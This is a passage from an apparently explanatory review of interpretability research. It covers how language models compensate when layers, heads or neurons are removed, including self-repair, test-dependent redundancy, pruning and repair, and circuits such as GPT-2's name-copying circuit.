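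The many paths through a residual network explain how it can keep running without a layer, but they don't show that the remaining layers share the missing layer's function. A residual network with random weights has as many paths as a trained one, and so does a network in which one layer does all the useful computation. Concluding that the layers share a function requires a further claim, such as refinement or averaging.

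Zou and colleagues rely on iterative refinement, which implies distributed structure. But the largest removals in language models are poor evidence for it, because Gromov and colleagues took blocks mostly from the deeper half of the network, where layers have the least effect. The models may have survived largely because those layers added little that the test required.

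## Do later layers take over the work of a removed one?

Some layers share work and some do little even before anything is removed, but a deletion can also change what the remaining layers do. In the single-number example, layer 3 added 1 when layer 2 was present but might add 3 when layer 2 is gone, which would fully make up for the deletion. Researchers call this self-repair. Later parts of the network produce different outputs that offset the loss, within the same run and with the same weights.

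In self-repair, a later layer contributes more once an earlier one is removed, and the weights don't change as they would in retraining. Layer 9 in the example of the model that answers in French is a spare copy instead, because it detects the language in every run and does exactly the same thing whether or not layer 5 is there.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters, built like DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured the importance of each attention part and each MLP in two ways.

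A part's direct effect is the amount it adds straight to the logit of the model's top token. (A logit is the score that the model turns into a probability.) The final stream is a sum, so an experimenter can measure this effect by passing only that part's term through the last step. The total effect is the change in that logit when the experimenter ablates the part and lets every later layer respond. McGrath and colleagues used resample ablation and averaged the results over 15 alternative prompts.

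For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because an ablation removes the direct contribution and may also remove input that later layers use. To find out why it was smaller, the researchers ablated one part at a time and measured the direct effects of all the others again. When they ablated the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more to the answer, while other attention parts hardly changed. Several late MLPs had been lowering the answer's logit, and they now lowered it less.

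McGrath and colleagues called the growth in layer 20's contribution the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. After ablations in the middle layers, larger contributions from attention and weaker suppression by MLPs together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Attention accounted for more of the compensation after early ablations. When layer 23 was ablated, nearly all of it came from MLPs lowering the logit less than before.

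Earlier researchers suspected that dropout during training teaches models to compensate, but this model's developers used neither dropout nor any similar technique. McGrath and colleagues offer the conjecture that training might sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would reward robustness.

### What a small loss can hide

Suppose that four sources contribute to the logit of the right answer, and an experimenter ablates the first.

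| Source | Intact | After ablating A |
|---|---|---|
| Attention part A | +2.0 | 0 |
| Later attention part B | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Late MLP C | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Everything else | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| **Logit of the right answer** | **7.7** | **7.1** |

The ablation costs 0.6, although A was contributing 2.0. Self-repair is the difference between the change in the logit and the change in A's direct effect:

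self-repair = −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4

Self-repair restores 70 percent of what A contributed to the right answer's logit. Compared with a rival token whose logit stays the same, the right answer's odds fall by a factor of 1.8, instead of the 7.4 expected without self-repair. Anyone ranking parts by the damage from ablation would therefore put A below a part that contributes only 1.0 to the logit but triggers no self-repair.

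B and C each supply half of the repair. B takes over some of A's work. In the intact network, C cancels 0.7 of what A writes before it reaches the output, and removing A also removes this cancellation. To that extent, the small ablation effect accurately measures A's net contribution, and the direct effect overstates it. McGrath and colleagues call C's behaviour erasure. Their figure of 70 percent includes both kinds of change, so it overstates how much work later layers take over.

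*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally why an ablation score depends on the state of the rest of the network. An experimenter can put a head's output from the wrong prompt into a normal run and measure what is lost, or put its normal output into a run on the wrong prompt and measure what is gained. If the head's effect didn't depend on the other parts, the two tests would agree. On sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple, the two tests' rankings of the heads in GPT-2 medium had a correlation of only 0.15, but they agreed almost perfectly on a grammar task in which the two prompts differed by a single word.

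### Rescaling and a few neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text. They ablated single attention heads in several model families, using up to a million tokens of the Pile, and focused on the 2 percent of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Ablating many of the heads in later layers harmed the model's predictions less than those heads' direct effects implied.

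This was true even of heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no attention part or MLP comes afterwards to compensate. The only thing left to respond is the final LayerNorm, which rescales the stream before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, because the parts of a network often push in similar directions. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, instead of the original S, and everything that remains counts for more:

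change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, and the logit falls by only 0.21.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough indication, partly because they had to limit each token's figure to between 0 and 100 percent. Elsewhere in the paper they give 30 percent as LayerNorm's share of the repair, which is a different quantity.

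The estimate also depends on what counts as a direct effect. Rushing and Nanda kept the LayerNorm scale fixed when they calculated direct effects. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared that method with one that lets the scale change when a head's term is removed from the final stream. In GPT-2 small, the two methods' results differed by 49 percent on average. If the change in scale counts as part of the direct effect, much of what Rushing and Nanda attribute to LayerNorm is no longer repair. The two methods agreed exactly in a version of the model that Baroni and colleagues had retrained to work without LayerNorm.

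The final rescaling also can't replace information that the head supplied. It multiplies all token scores by essentially the same factor, which makes the model more confident in whatever ranking the remaining parts produce. This may help preserve the model's probabilities, but it can't explain why most top predictions stay the same when a layer is deleted.

Some of the remaining repair comes from a few neurons in the last MLP whose effect weakens, like C's in the table. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the most helpful of that MLP's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. But which neurons helped varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that around 40 percent of the neurons in the last layer change slightly,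 and that these changes largely cancel out.

Self-repair was also unreliable. For the same head, it could make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, so that ablating the head improved the prediction.

All this makes a dedicated backup system unlikely. Such a system would presumably use the same parts each time and restore roughly what was lost, but different neurons contribute on different prompts, and the amount of repair varies widely. LayerNorm responds to any change in the stream's size, whatever the cause. Even the so-called backup heads in a known name-copying circuit sometimes copy names in other texts when nothing is missing. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally, but came to think that much of the effect could be a by-product of other mechanisms.

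*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports another by-product of this kind inside attention. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions, and the weights must add up to 1. Suppose three positions hold the values 1, 1 and 0, with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the output is 1. If an experimenter removes the score behind the first weight, all the weight moves to the second position and the output is still 1. The output changes only if the experimenter removes both scores. Edin and colleagues found cases like this in every input they tested. Deleting a layer that had helped to direct attention to one position might therefore have no visible effect if another position held the same information.

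### Compensation that was already there

Several 2026 studies examined whether the parts that compensate for an ablation become active after it or were already responding to the removed part beforehand.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in intact models from five of seven families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, what a layer in the first two thirds of the network contributes tends to point partly against the contribution of the layer just before it. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. When the researchers made the earlier layer's contribution larger or smaller, the next layer's opposition rose or fell almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, some of the next layers contributed in the same direction as the missing layer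 had, partly replacing it.

Models learn this pattern during pretraining. It was absent from OLMo 7B after 5 percent of training and had begun to appear by 21 percent. The pattern can't explain all self-repair, because GPT-2 models lack it and still compensate for ablated heads. Patrawala and colleagues also caution that the compensation they saw may come from a separate mechanism.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested the question more directly in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 percent of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal in these core neurons using a dose, λ. At a dose of 1, a neuron keeps its normal value. At −1, it takes the value it would have for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at 0 it is halfway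 between. They measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict at each dose.

A backup that switches on after a failure should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then rise. Instead, the contributions closely followed straight lines:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two others, with a median error of 9 percent of each unit's range. Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those had a negative γ, meaning they worked against the core neurons. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 units counterweights.

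B and C in the table could both be counterweights. If λ is the strength of A's signal, B's contribution could be 1.2 − 0.7λ and C's could be −0.1 − 0.7λ. Both would then respond to A in the same fixed way, and neither would have to detect that A is missing. When A is removed, B looks like a backup switching on and C like a brake being released only because B's contribution starts out positive and C's starts out negative.

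Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the response in these experiments, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent. However, the two figures measure different things, and giving a neuron its value from an opposite statement doesn't necessarily shrink the stream as much as removing a head does. The study's main limit is that it covers only one task, with the verdict read from a single token, and only units whose links to words such as "true" and "false" were visible in the weights.

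*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls backup heads "dormant", but its results partly support a graded response. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads contributed more as the researchers removed more of the heads that normally copy a name. With all three of those heads removed, the backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The lead fell by a further 0.57 when the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, which shows that the backups' response helped preserve the answer. About 80 percent of the growth in their contribution remained when the researchers kept LayerNorm's scale fixed, so rescaling doesn't explain most of it.

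### Coordination between identifiable parts

Self-repair appears to depend on what was removed and not only on the size of the disturbance, so it is probably not just an accident of feeding a network unusual inputs. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the known backups did not stand out in their response. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for whole blocks of an image model, where compensation depended partly on what the removed block had computed. Neither result requires that a backup system exists.

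This gives Hendrycks and Hiscott some support, because a counterweight is hard to understand without the signal it opposes. But the organisation here lies in the connections between particular parts, not in the population-wide patterns that representation engineering studies. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict from the weights alone which units would respond most strongly.

The compensation also often comes from only a few parts. Layer 20's contribution grew while those of other attention layers barely changed, and eight heads did much of the repair in GPT-2 small. Rushing and Nanda found many small changes in other neurons, so these few parts probably don't account for all of the compensation, but it is far from evenly spread over the network.

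Compensation isn't universal either. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports finding no strong, compact backup in any of four models after removing the circuit they used for the concept of being animate, though the search could have missed a more widely spread one. The amount of repair can also change with training. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), self-repair for one name-copying head grew steadily as the model trained further on that task, until it shifted abruptly.

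It is unclear how much self-repair contributes when a whole layer is deleted from a language model. Most of the experiments here ablated a head, a neuron or half a layer, and many measured only the logit of one answer. Rescaling may matter more in a deletion, since Rushing and Nanda found that replacing a head's output with zeros can change the stream's size more than resampling does. An experimenter could measure the overall contribution by running the model twice with the same layer deleted, once normally and once with every later layer's output held at its value from the intact model. If the model did better in the normal run, the later layers' responses to the deletion would have helped more than they hurt.

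## Is redundancy a property of the network or of the test?

Researchers who prune models often write as if each trained network had a fixed set of redundant layers, which a good enough method would find. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this the structural view. They defend a functional view, on which a layer is redundant only relative to a test, meaning a performance measure and the data it is applied to. The choice between these views affects Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument, because under premise 4 unneeded components are uninformative. If a model needs a layer for one test but not for another, it doesn't follow from premise 4 that the layer is uninformative in general.

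### Two criteria for the same models

Kim and colleagues treat pruning as a search. For a given test, the best set of M layers to remove is

S* = the set S of M layers that minimises loss(model without S)

and a layer is functionally redundant on that test if it belongs to the best set. If the structural view were right, changing the test should leave S* much the same.

The researchers removed seven or nine layers from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, without repairing the models afterwards. They chose the layers using either perplexity on C4, a large collection of web text, or the margin by which a model favours right answers over wrong ones on common-sense questions. A 32-layer model has about 3.4 million possible sets of seven layers, so they used seven search methods, from simply ranking the layers to evolutionary search, rather than trying every set. The perplexity criterion mostly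 picked neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of the network, while the common-sense criterion picked more scattered ones.

The ranges below cover the seven search methods for Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity is averaged over three texts, and accuracy over six multiple-choice tests.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10.3 | 75.9 |
| Without 7 layers, chosen by perplexity | 19.6 to 21.0 | 57.1 to 60.3 |
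| Without 7 layers, chosen by common-sense questions | 166 to 1,370 | 57.7 to 62.5 |

Perplexity roughly doubled even when Kim and colleagues chose which layers to remove with the aim of keeping it low. When they chose by performance on common-sense questions, it rose at least sixteenfold. Accuracy was nearly the same under both criteria, and on Qwen3-8B the models pruned by perplexity did slightly better on the questions, on average, than those pruned by common-sense performance. These results strongly support the functional view for text prediction but only weakly support it for question answering. Kim and colleagues changed the measure and the data together, so they can't tell which caused the difference, and they ran each search only once.

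Fixing the test doesn't always settle which layers are redundant either. When the seven methods each used perplexity to choose seven layers to remove from Qwen3-8B, they chose 19 different layers in total, and no layer appeared in all seven sets. Yet six of the seven pruned models had perplexities between 22.9 and 25.9, so several quite different sets of layers were about equally dispensable.

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, found a much larger effect on question answering. They removed 10 of the 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, using the same search and repair each time but different criteria for choosing the layers. When they chose layers by how well the model predicted Wikipedia text, its MMLU score fell from 80.8 to 24.7 percent, which is chance level. When they chose by performance on separate MMLU questions, the score was 75.1 percent. The model pruned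 for Wikipedia text still put most of its probability on the four answer letters, so its low score wasn't simply a failure to use the answer format.

This is because MMLU depends on middle layers that matter little for predicting Wikipedia text. It also helps explain why MMLU scores held up when Gromov and colleagues removed mainly deep layers. By premise 4, a researcher who tested only text prediction would dismiss the middle layers as uninformative, although Qwen3-14B needs them to answer exam questions.

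A layer can hurt performance on one test and be essential on another. *TELL-TALE* (2025) reports that removing layer 3 from a Llama model improved its score on a hard version of GSM8K, whereas removing early layers reduced accuracy on common-sense questions to nearly zero.

### Four meanings of "spare"

Researchers can also disagree about how to alter the layer. Besides replacement, interchange and deletion, Garcia tries averaging, which merges two layers into one whose weights are the mean of theirs. This tests whether the two layers' weights are compatible.

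For replacement and interchange, Garcia measures how far the model's predictions move:

d_replace(i, j) = max( average KL(p ‖ p_i←j), average KL(p ‖ p_j←i) )

d_interchange(i, j) = average KL(p ‖ p_i↔j)

Here p is the intact model's probabilities, i←j means that a copy of layer j's weights overwrites layer i, and i↔j means that the two layers swap positions. Each average is over a set of prompts. The replacement measure uses the worse result of the two directions, so two layers count as similar only if each can replace the other.

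In Qwen3-8B, swapping layers 25 and 26 gives an interchange distance of 0.056, but replacing one with the other gives a replacement distance of 0.334. Across 102 pairs of layers at most three positions apart, 18 had an interchange distance below 0.10, and none had a replacement distance that low. Yet deleting layer 17 raised perplexity by only 2.5 percent. A model can therefore lose a layer with little increase in perplexity even if that layer has no close duplicate nearby.

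Garcia then used each distance to choose three layers to delete, and included a random choice for comparison. Layer numbers start from 0.

| Model | Basis of choice | Layers deleted | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Interchange | 15, 17, 20 | 10.2 percent |
| Qwen3-8B | Replacement | 28, 31, 32 | 48.1 percent |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 10, 20, 25 | 17.2 percent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Interchange | 24, 25, 26 | 40.3 percent |
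| Llama-3.1-8B | Replacement | 9, 10, 11 | 39.1 percent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 14, 19, 22 | 40.4 percent |

On Qwen3-8B, choosing layers by replacement did almost five times as much damage as choosing them by interchange, and more than the random choice. The 10.2 percent figure comes from a version of the interchange rule that Garcia restricted to a cluster of similar layers. Without that restriction, the figure was 15.3 percent, close to that of the random choice.

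On Llama-3.1-8B, the two distances picked sets of three layers with none in common, yet deleting either set did the same damage as deleting a random three. Garcia describes both distances as picking comparably safe layers. The model seems to have many sets of three layers whose removal does about equal damage, rather than particular spare layers that both methods found. The distances did carry some information, because with five layers deleted the damage was about 85 percent for each distance, compared with 142 percent for a random choice.

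Averaging weights gave the most extreme disagreement. Layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium are the model's most similar pair by replacement distance, and deleting layer 5 raised perplexity by only 5.1 percent, but merging the two layers by averaging their weights raised it by 677 percent. Garcia attributes this to the layers computing nearly the same function with differently arranged weights. For example, if two layers had the same neurons in a different order, averaging would blend unrelated neurons and ruin both.

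Circuit research has the same problem. To check a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) varied details of this check, such as the values used to replace ablated activations and whether to ablate components or the connections between them. For a well-known circuit, one version gave a typical score well above 100 percent, which would mean the circuit works better alone than inside the model. With a different method, the circuit's discoverers might have found a different circuit. So the dependence on the test doesn't favour organisation over components, because claims about how components connect depend on the test just as much.

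### Costs that don't add up

Premise 3 is about removing layers one at a time, which poorly predicts the effect of removing several together. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia deleted layers 5, 13 and 15 separately, and perplexity rose by 5.1, 6.5 and 5.4 percent. Deleting all three together raised it by 22.3 percent. The separate increases add up to 17.0 percent, or 18.0 percent if they compound, so the layers partly compensated for one another.

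Su and colleagues measured such interactions exhaustively. They divided four models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters into groups of two layers each. They then evaluated every possible set of up to six missing groups (four in the largest model), with and without repair, which came to about 53,000 sets. If c(S) is the rise in loss when the set S is missing, the interaction between two groups is

μ(i, j) = c({i, j}) − c({i}) − c({j})

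A positive interaction value means that removing two components together does more damage than the sum of removing each alone. In the model that answers in French, deleting layer 5 or layer 9 alone does no damage, but deleting both ruins the behaviour, so all of the damage comes from the interaction.

A few groups were critical: removing any one of them alone more than doubled perplexity. Among the rest, the interaction was positive for groups close together and faded almost to zero beyond about ten layers. Without repair, it is therefore best to spread out the removed groups. When four or more groups were removed, the best set in every model consisted of two or three separate stretches, and removing the best single block instead gave a perplexity 18 to 588 percent higher. Choosing the groups that raised perplexity least when removed alone also worked badly. In Gemma-3-4B, removing the four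 groups chosen this way gave a perplexity 581 percent above the best possible.

Su and colleagues tested several explanations for the interaction. It remained when they replaced the missing groups with their average contributions, so a simple shift in the stream doesn't explain it. The extent to which later layers restored the missing contribution didn't explain it either. Only the explanation that nearby layers compute similar functions had partial support. After allowing for distance, groups with more similar contributions interacted more in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but not clearly in the other two models. This is some evidence that neighbouring layers share work, which fits the iterative refinement account.

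Removing scattered layers may not be less harmful than removing adjacent ones in every kind of network. *Six Layers Less* (2026) removed layers from the encoder of Whisper, a speech recognition model. After six layers had been removed, the least harmful seventh removal joined existing gaps into a run of five missing layers. However, the test varied only the seventh removal.

### What repair changes

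With repair, Su and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern. Their repair comes from an earlier method called ReplaceMe and requires no retraining. It adjusts the last layer before each gap so that its output imitates what the missing layers used to produce. Let m be the output of that layer's MLP, y the rest of the stream at that point, and h the stream as it left the missing layers in the intact model. The method finds the matrix T that brings

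y + mT

as close as possible to h over a sample of text. It then merges T into the existing weights, so the repaired model is no larger than the pruned one.

With this repair, the best layers to remove now formed one or two continuous blocks. A single matrix can make up for a whole block, including the joint effect of its layers. When there are several gaps, Su and colleagues fit each matrix as if the rest of the network were intact, even though other layers are missing too. When they removed 8 of the 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, the best scattered set raised perplexity from 15.0 to 23.1. Repairing that set raised it slightly further, to 25.6. The best set under repair, a single block, gave a perplexity of 19.1.

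The layers that are easiest to repair are thus not those the original network can most easily lose. In a separate test, when Su and colleagues left out the repair for the sets of layers their search had chosen with it, perplexity was about four times as high on average.

A successful repair shows that a simple formula can approximate the missing layers' contribution, at least on the text in the sample. It doesn't show that those layers did little, or that the remaining ones already did the same job, because T is fitted to copy what the missing layers did. In Llama 3.1 8B, T contains about 17 million numbers, all chosen for this purpose. Recovery after further training is also hard to interpret, because a model can improve simply by getting used to the kind of text in the test. After allowing for this, Garcia found that brief training undid 48 to 60 percent of the damage from pruning Qwen3-8B.

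Leaving out the repair creates a different problem, known from work on images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in a set of photographs with a constant colour. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 percent. But new classifiers with the same design, trained on the altered photographs, reached 63.5 percent, so most of the useful information remained. The first classifier had failed largely because it had never seen such images. Hooker and colleagues therefore recommend retraining, but acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one under study.

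The same choice arises with layers, and behaviour that survives without repair is still the clearest evidence about the original network. The experiments that remove the most layers usually rely on repair, so they add little to Hendrycks and Hiscott's case.

### Patterns that recur

Defenders of the structural view can reply that some results recur whatever the test, and the best example is the importance of the first layer. Deleting it severely damaged the language models that Belrose and colleagues and Lad and colleagues studied. In GPT-2 Medium, it fails the replacement and interchange tests as well as the deletion test. *AutoCompress* (2026) uses a different importance score and also ranks it far above the other layers. The first group was critical in all four models that Su and colleagues tested, and every best set kept it. Shrestha and colleagues mostly left the first layer out of their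 single-layer experiments because removing it gave such poor results.

Some of this agreement is automatic, because certain methods never consider removing the first layer. The repair that Su and colleagues used, for instance, adjusts a layer before the gap, and the first layer has none before it. But the unrepaired deletions alone show that the pattern is real. It also has a plausible cause, since almost any text task needs the token information that the first layer seems to supply.

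Several of the researchers who defended the functional view also wrote *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Their method chooses layers to remove by how similar the stream is at different depths. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and for each model the seven layers it picked stayed the same whether they used 32 or 512 samples, short or long passages, or web text or Wikipedia.

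This stability shows that one method gives consistent results, but other methods in the same paper picked different layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, a method that chooses layers by how much their removal affects perplexity mostly removed layers 8 to 12, while Yun and colleagues mostly removed 22 to 27. The perplexity method gave better perplexity (18.6 against 42.0), and theirs gave better accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests (57.2 percent against 49.4). They also point out that similar streams don't imply that two layers do the same thing. In *SimDiff*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an older method of choosing layers by similarity can fail badly. Llama-2-7B declined fairly gently as the method removed more layers, but Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed abruptly.

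The network matters too, because the same test can give different results on different networks. For example, moving the step that rescales the stream was enough to make a small model's late layers critical. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites evidence that training can change which layers of an image model resemble one another, even when the architecture stays the same.

Redundancy therefore depends on both the network and the test, much as solubility depends on both the substance and the solvent, and it makes little sense to call a layer redundant without naming the test. The first layer's importance comes closest to being a property of the network alone, at least in language models of the usual design, because it has held on nearly every test. The evidence that other layers are redundant is weaker, because a network that passes one test without a layer may fail another.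 For example, layers that Qwen3-14B could do without when predicting Wikipedia text were essential for MMLU.

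## Can single components still carry a function in such networks?

A network that can work without most of its layers may still depend on one small part for a particular function, as the layers critical for arithmetic suggest. Experiments on single attention heads, small circuits and single neurons test how concentrated a function can be, and their results don't all agree.

### Heads in the last layer of Qwen3-8B

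Song and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B needs its last layer, number 35, to solve GSM8K problems. They then removed that layer's 32 attention heads one at a time. Most removals lowered accuracy little or not at all, but removing certain heads individually lowered it by about 0.6, roughly as much as removing one of the model's most critical layers.

The model seems to need each of these heads, so they can't be spare copies of one another. Heads in Qwen3-8B also come in groups that share key and value projections, and removing different heads from the same group caused similar damage, so the group may be a better unit than the head.

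There are two reasons for caution. No later layer can compensate for the loss of a head in layer 35, so that head may look more important than an equally useful one in a middle layer. Song and colleagues also call these "reasoning heads" based only on GSM8K, but removing a head that the model needs for writing any kind of answer would give the same result. Nepal and colleagues controlled for this in their layer-removal experiment by also testing general knowledge, but the head experiment has no such control.

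Results were much weaker in other models, so the evidence that a single head can carry a whole ability comes mainly from one layer of one model. In the first Llama model, with 7 billion parameters, removing any single head in layer 8 lowered the key-value retrieval score by at most 0.05. In the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest drops on GSM8K from removing one head were about 0.03 in layer 12, 0.015 in layer 18 and 0.008 in layer 30, and removing some heads in layer 18 slightly improved the score. Song and colleagues interpret this too as reliance on a few specialised heads, but a loss of 0.008 is about 11 answers on the full GSM8K test of 1,319 problems, which could be noise.

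### A circuit with spare parts

A better-understood example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how the model completes sentences like the earlier one in which Mary and John go to the store and Mary gives the apple to someone. The right answer is the name that occurs only once, and the model ranks it above the other name 99.3 percent of the time.

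The researchers worked backwards from the output. At each step, they replaced what one attention head sends to a chosen later part of the model with what it would send if the sentence contained other names, then measured how much the right name's lead over the wrong one fell. They found 26 heads this way, which fall into seven classes.

| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | The second "Mary" | Find the first "Mary" and record its position |
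| Previous-token and induction heads | Just after the first "Mary", then the second "Mary" | Together supply the same position by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | The last word | Pass that position on, which steers the name movers away from "Mary" |
| Name movers | The last word | Attend to the remaining name, "John", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | The last word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
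| Backup name movers | The last word | Take over the copying if the name movers are gone |

The name movers copy names in general. When the researchers passed a name directly through the weights of one of these heads, the same name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

The circuit can also be used to design inputs that make GPT-2 small fail. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more errors when a text repeats both names. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the right name a second time, and the model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. An extra mention of the wrong name had no such effect (0.4 percent). They acknowledge that someone could have thought of such inputs without knowing the circuit.

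Yet the experiments on self-repair showed that the model hardly needs the heads that write its answer. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the correct name's lead fell by only 5 percent, because eight backup heads compensated. Four of the eight already behaved much like name movers in the intact model. The other four behaved in various ways, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

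This is a counterexample to premise 4, the claim that studying a component gives little insight into a behaviour that survives without it. GPT-2 small can still produce the name without the name movers, but anyone who ignored them would not know how it normally does so.

Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that nobody can understand the backups in isolation, and here they would have a point. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head to any method that scores heads one at a time in the intact model. Their own method removes a known set of heads, S, and looks for heads that matter more afterwards:

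score(u) = effect of removing u once S is gone − effect of removing u from the intact model

When S was the three name movers, a known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method restricted to the intact model. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing them separately.

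The method has worked less well elsewhere. In 12 tests on four kinds of head, its scores agreed with independently measured repair in 11, but the average agreement was only 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In eight other models, adding the heads it picked to an incomplete circuit always worked better than adding random heads, and worked better than adding the model's next most obvious candidates in five.

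*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) confirms the conditional role of the backup heads by removing whole groups of heads, though it uses only one sentence template. The strongest interaction it reports is between the name movers and the negative name movers. This may be because the negative heads mainly suppress names that the name movers have already written, and so have less effect once the name movers are removed.

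The 26 heads are not the whole explanation either. With all other heads replaced by their averages, the circuit kept 87 percent of the right name's lead. But when Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, they found gaps of up to 3.09, compared with an original lead of 3.56. They also left every MLP in place. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them at once made the task impossible. In this network, the copying step can be traced to particular heads, while the MLPs' contribution appears to be shared among them.

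### The layer that Mamba can't lose

Mamba is a type of language model with a residual stream but no attention. It reads tokens in order and updates a running state, which carries information from one position to later ones. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested a 48-layer version with 370 million parameters on a harder form of the same task. Three friends go to the office, two of them give the third a necklace, and the model has to name the third.

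Deleting each layer on its own showed that the model could not do without two of them, layers 0 and 39. When layers were removed cumulatively, each time choosing the one whose loss lowered accuracy least, about half could be removed with little effect. GPT-2 small was similarly robust.

Both results can hold because a skip connection carries the stream forward only within one position of the text. The name "Lucas" starts out in the stream at its own position, but the model has to produce it at the last word. Some layer must move it there, and if only one layer does, no skip connection can replace that layer. Layers that refine what is already at each position are much easier to do without.

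Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tested whether layer 39 moves information between positions by feeding every layer misleading information about the other positions. They then restored the correct information one layer at a time, always choosing the layer that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90 percent. They always restored layer 39 first. Layer 15 also appeared in every final set, although deleting it had not had an unusually large effect, so perhaps other layers can compensate for its loss in the otherwise intact model. Layer 0 was unnecessary for moving information in 82 percent of the sets. It probably matters because it processes each token in place, as the first layer does in other language models.

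They could also make the model output one name in place of another by altering the input to layer 39, using averages of the activity for particular names. This is better evidence than the deletion, which may only have disrupted later layers.

The step that moves the names is not shared across the whole network, even though half the layers are expendable. Their expendability is only weak evidence that the network shares the task, since many of those layers may have had no part in this one narrow task.

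### Do neurons have meanings of their own?

The units inside an MLP are smaller still. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the stream and adds that many copies of a fixed list of numbers back to it. The MLP's contribution is the sum over its n neurons:

MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

A neuron's activation a changes with the text, but the list w is fixed, so the neuron can push the stream only in one direction or its exact opposite.

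Most interpretability researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons, because many respond to things that seem unrelated. The best-known example, a neuron in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. If so, researchers can learn little from a single neuron and have to recover the concepts from patterns across many. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do this, and representation engineering is based on the assumption that concepts are found in such patterns.

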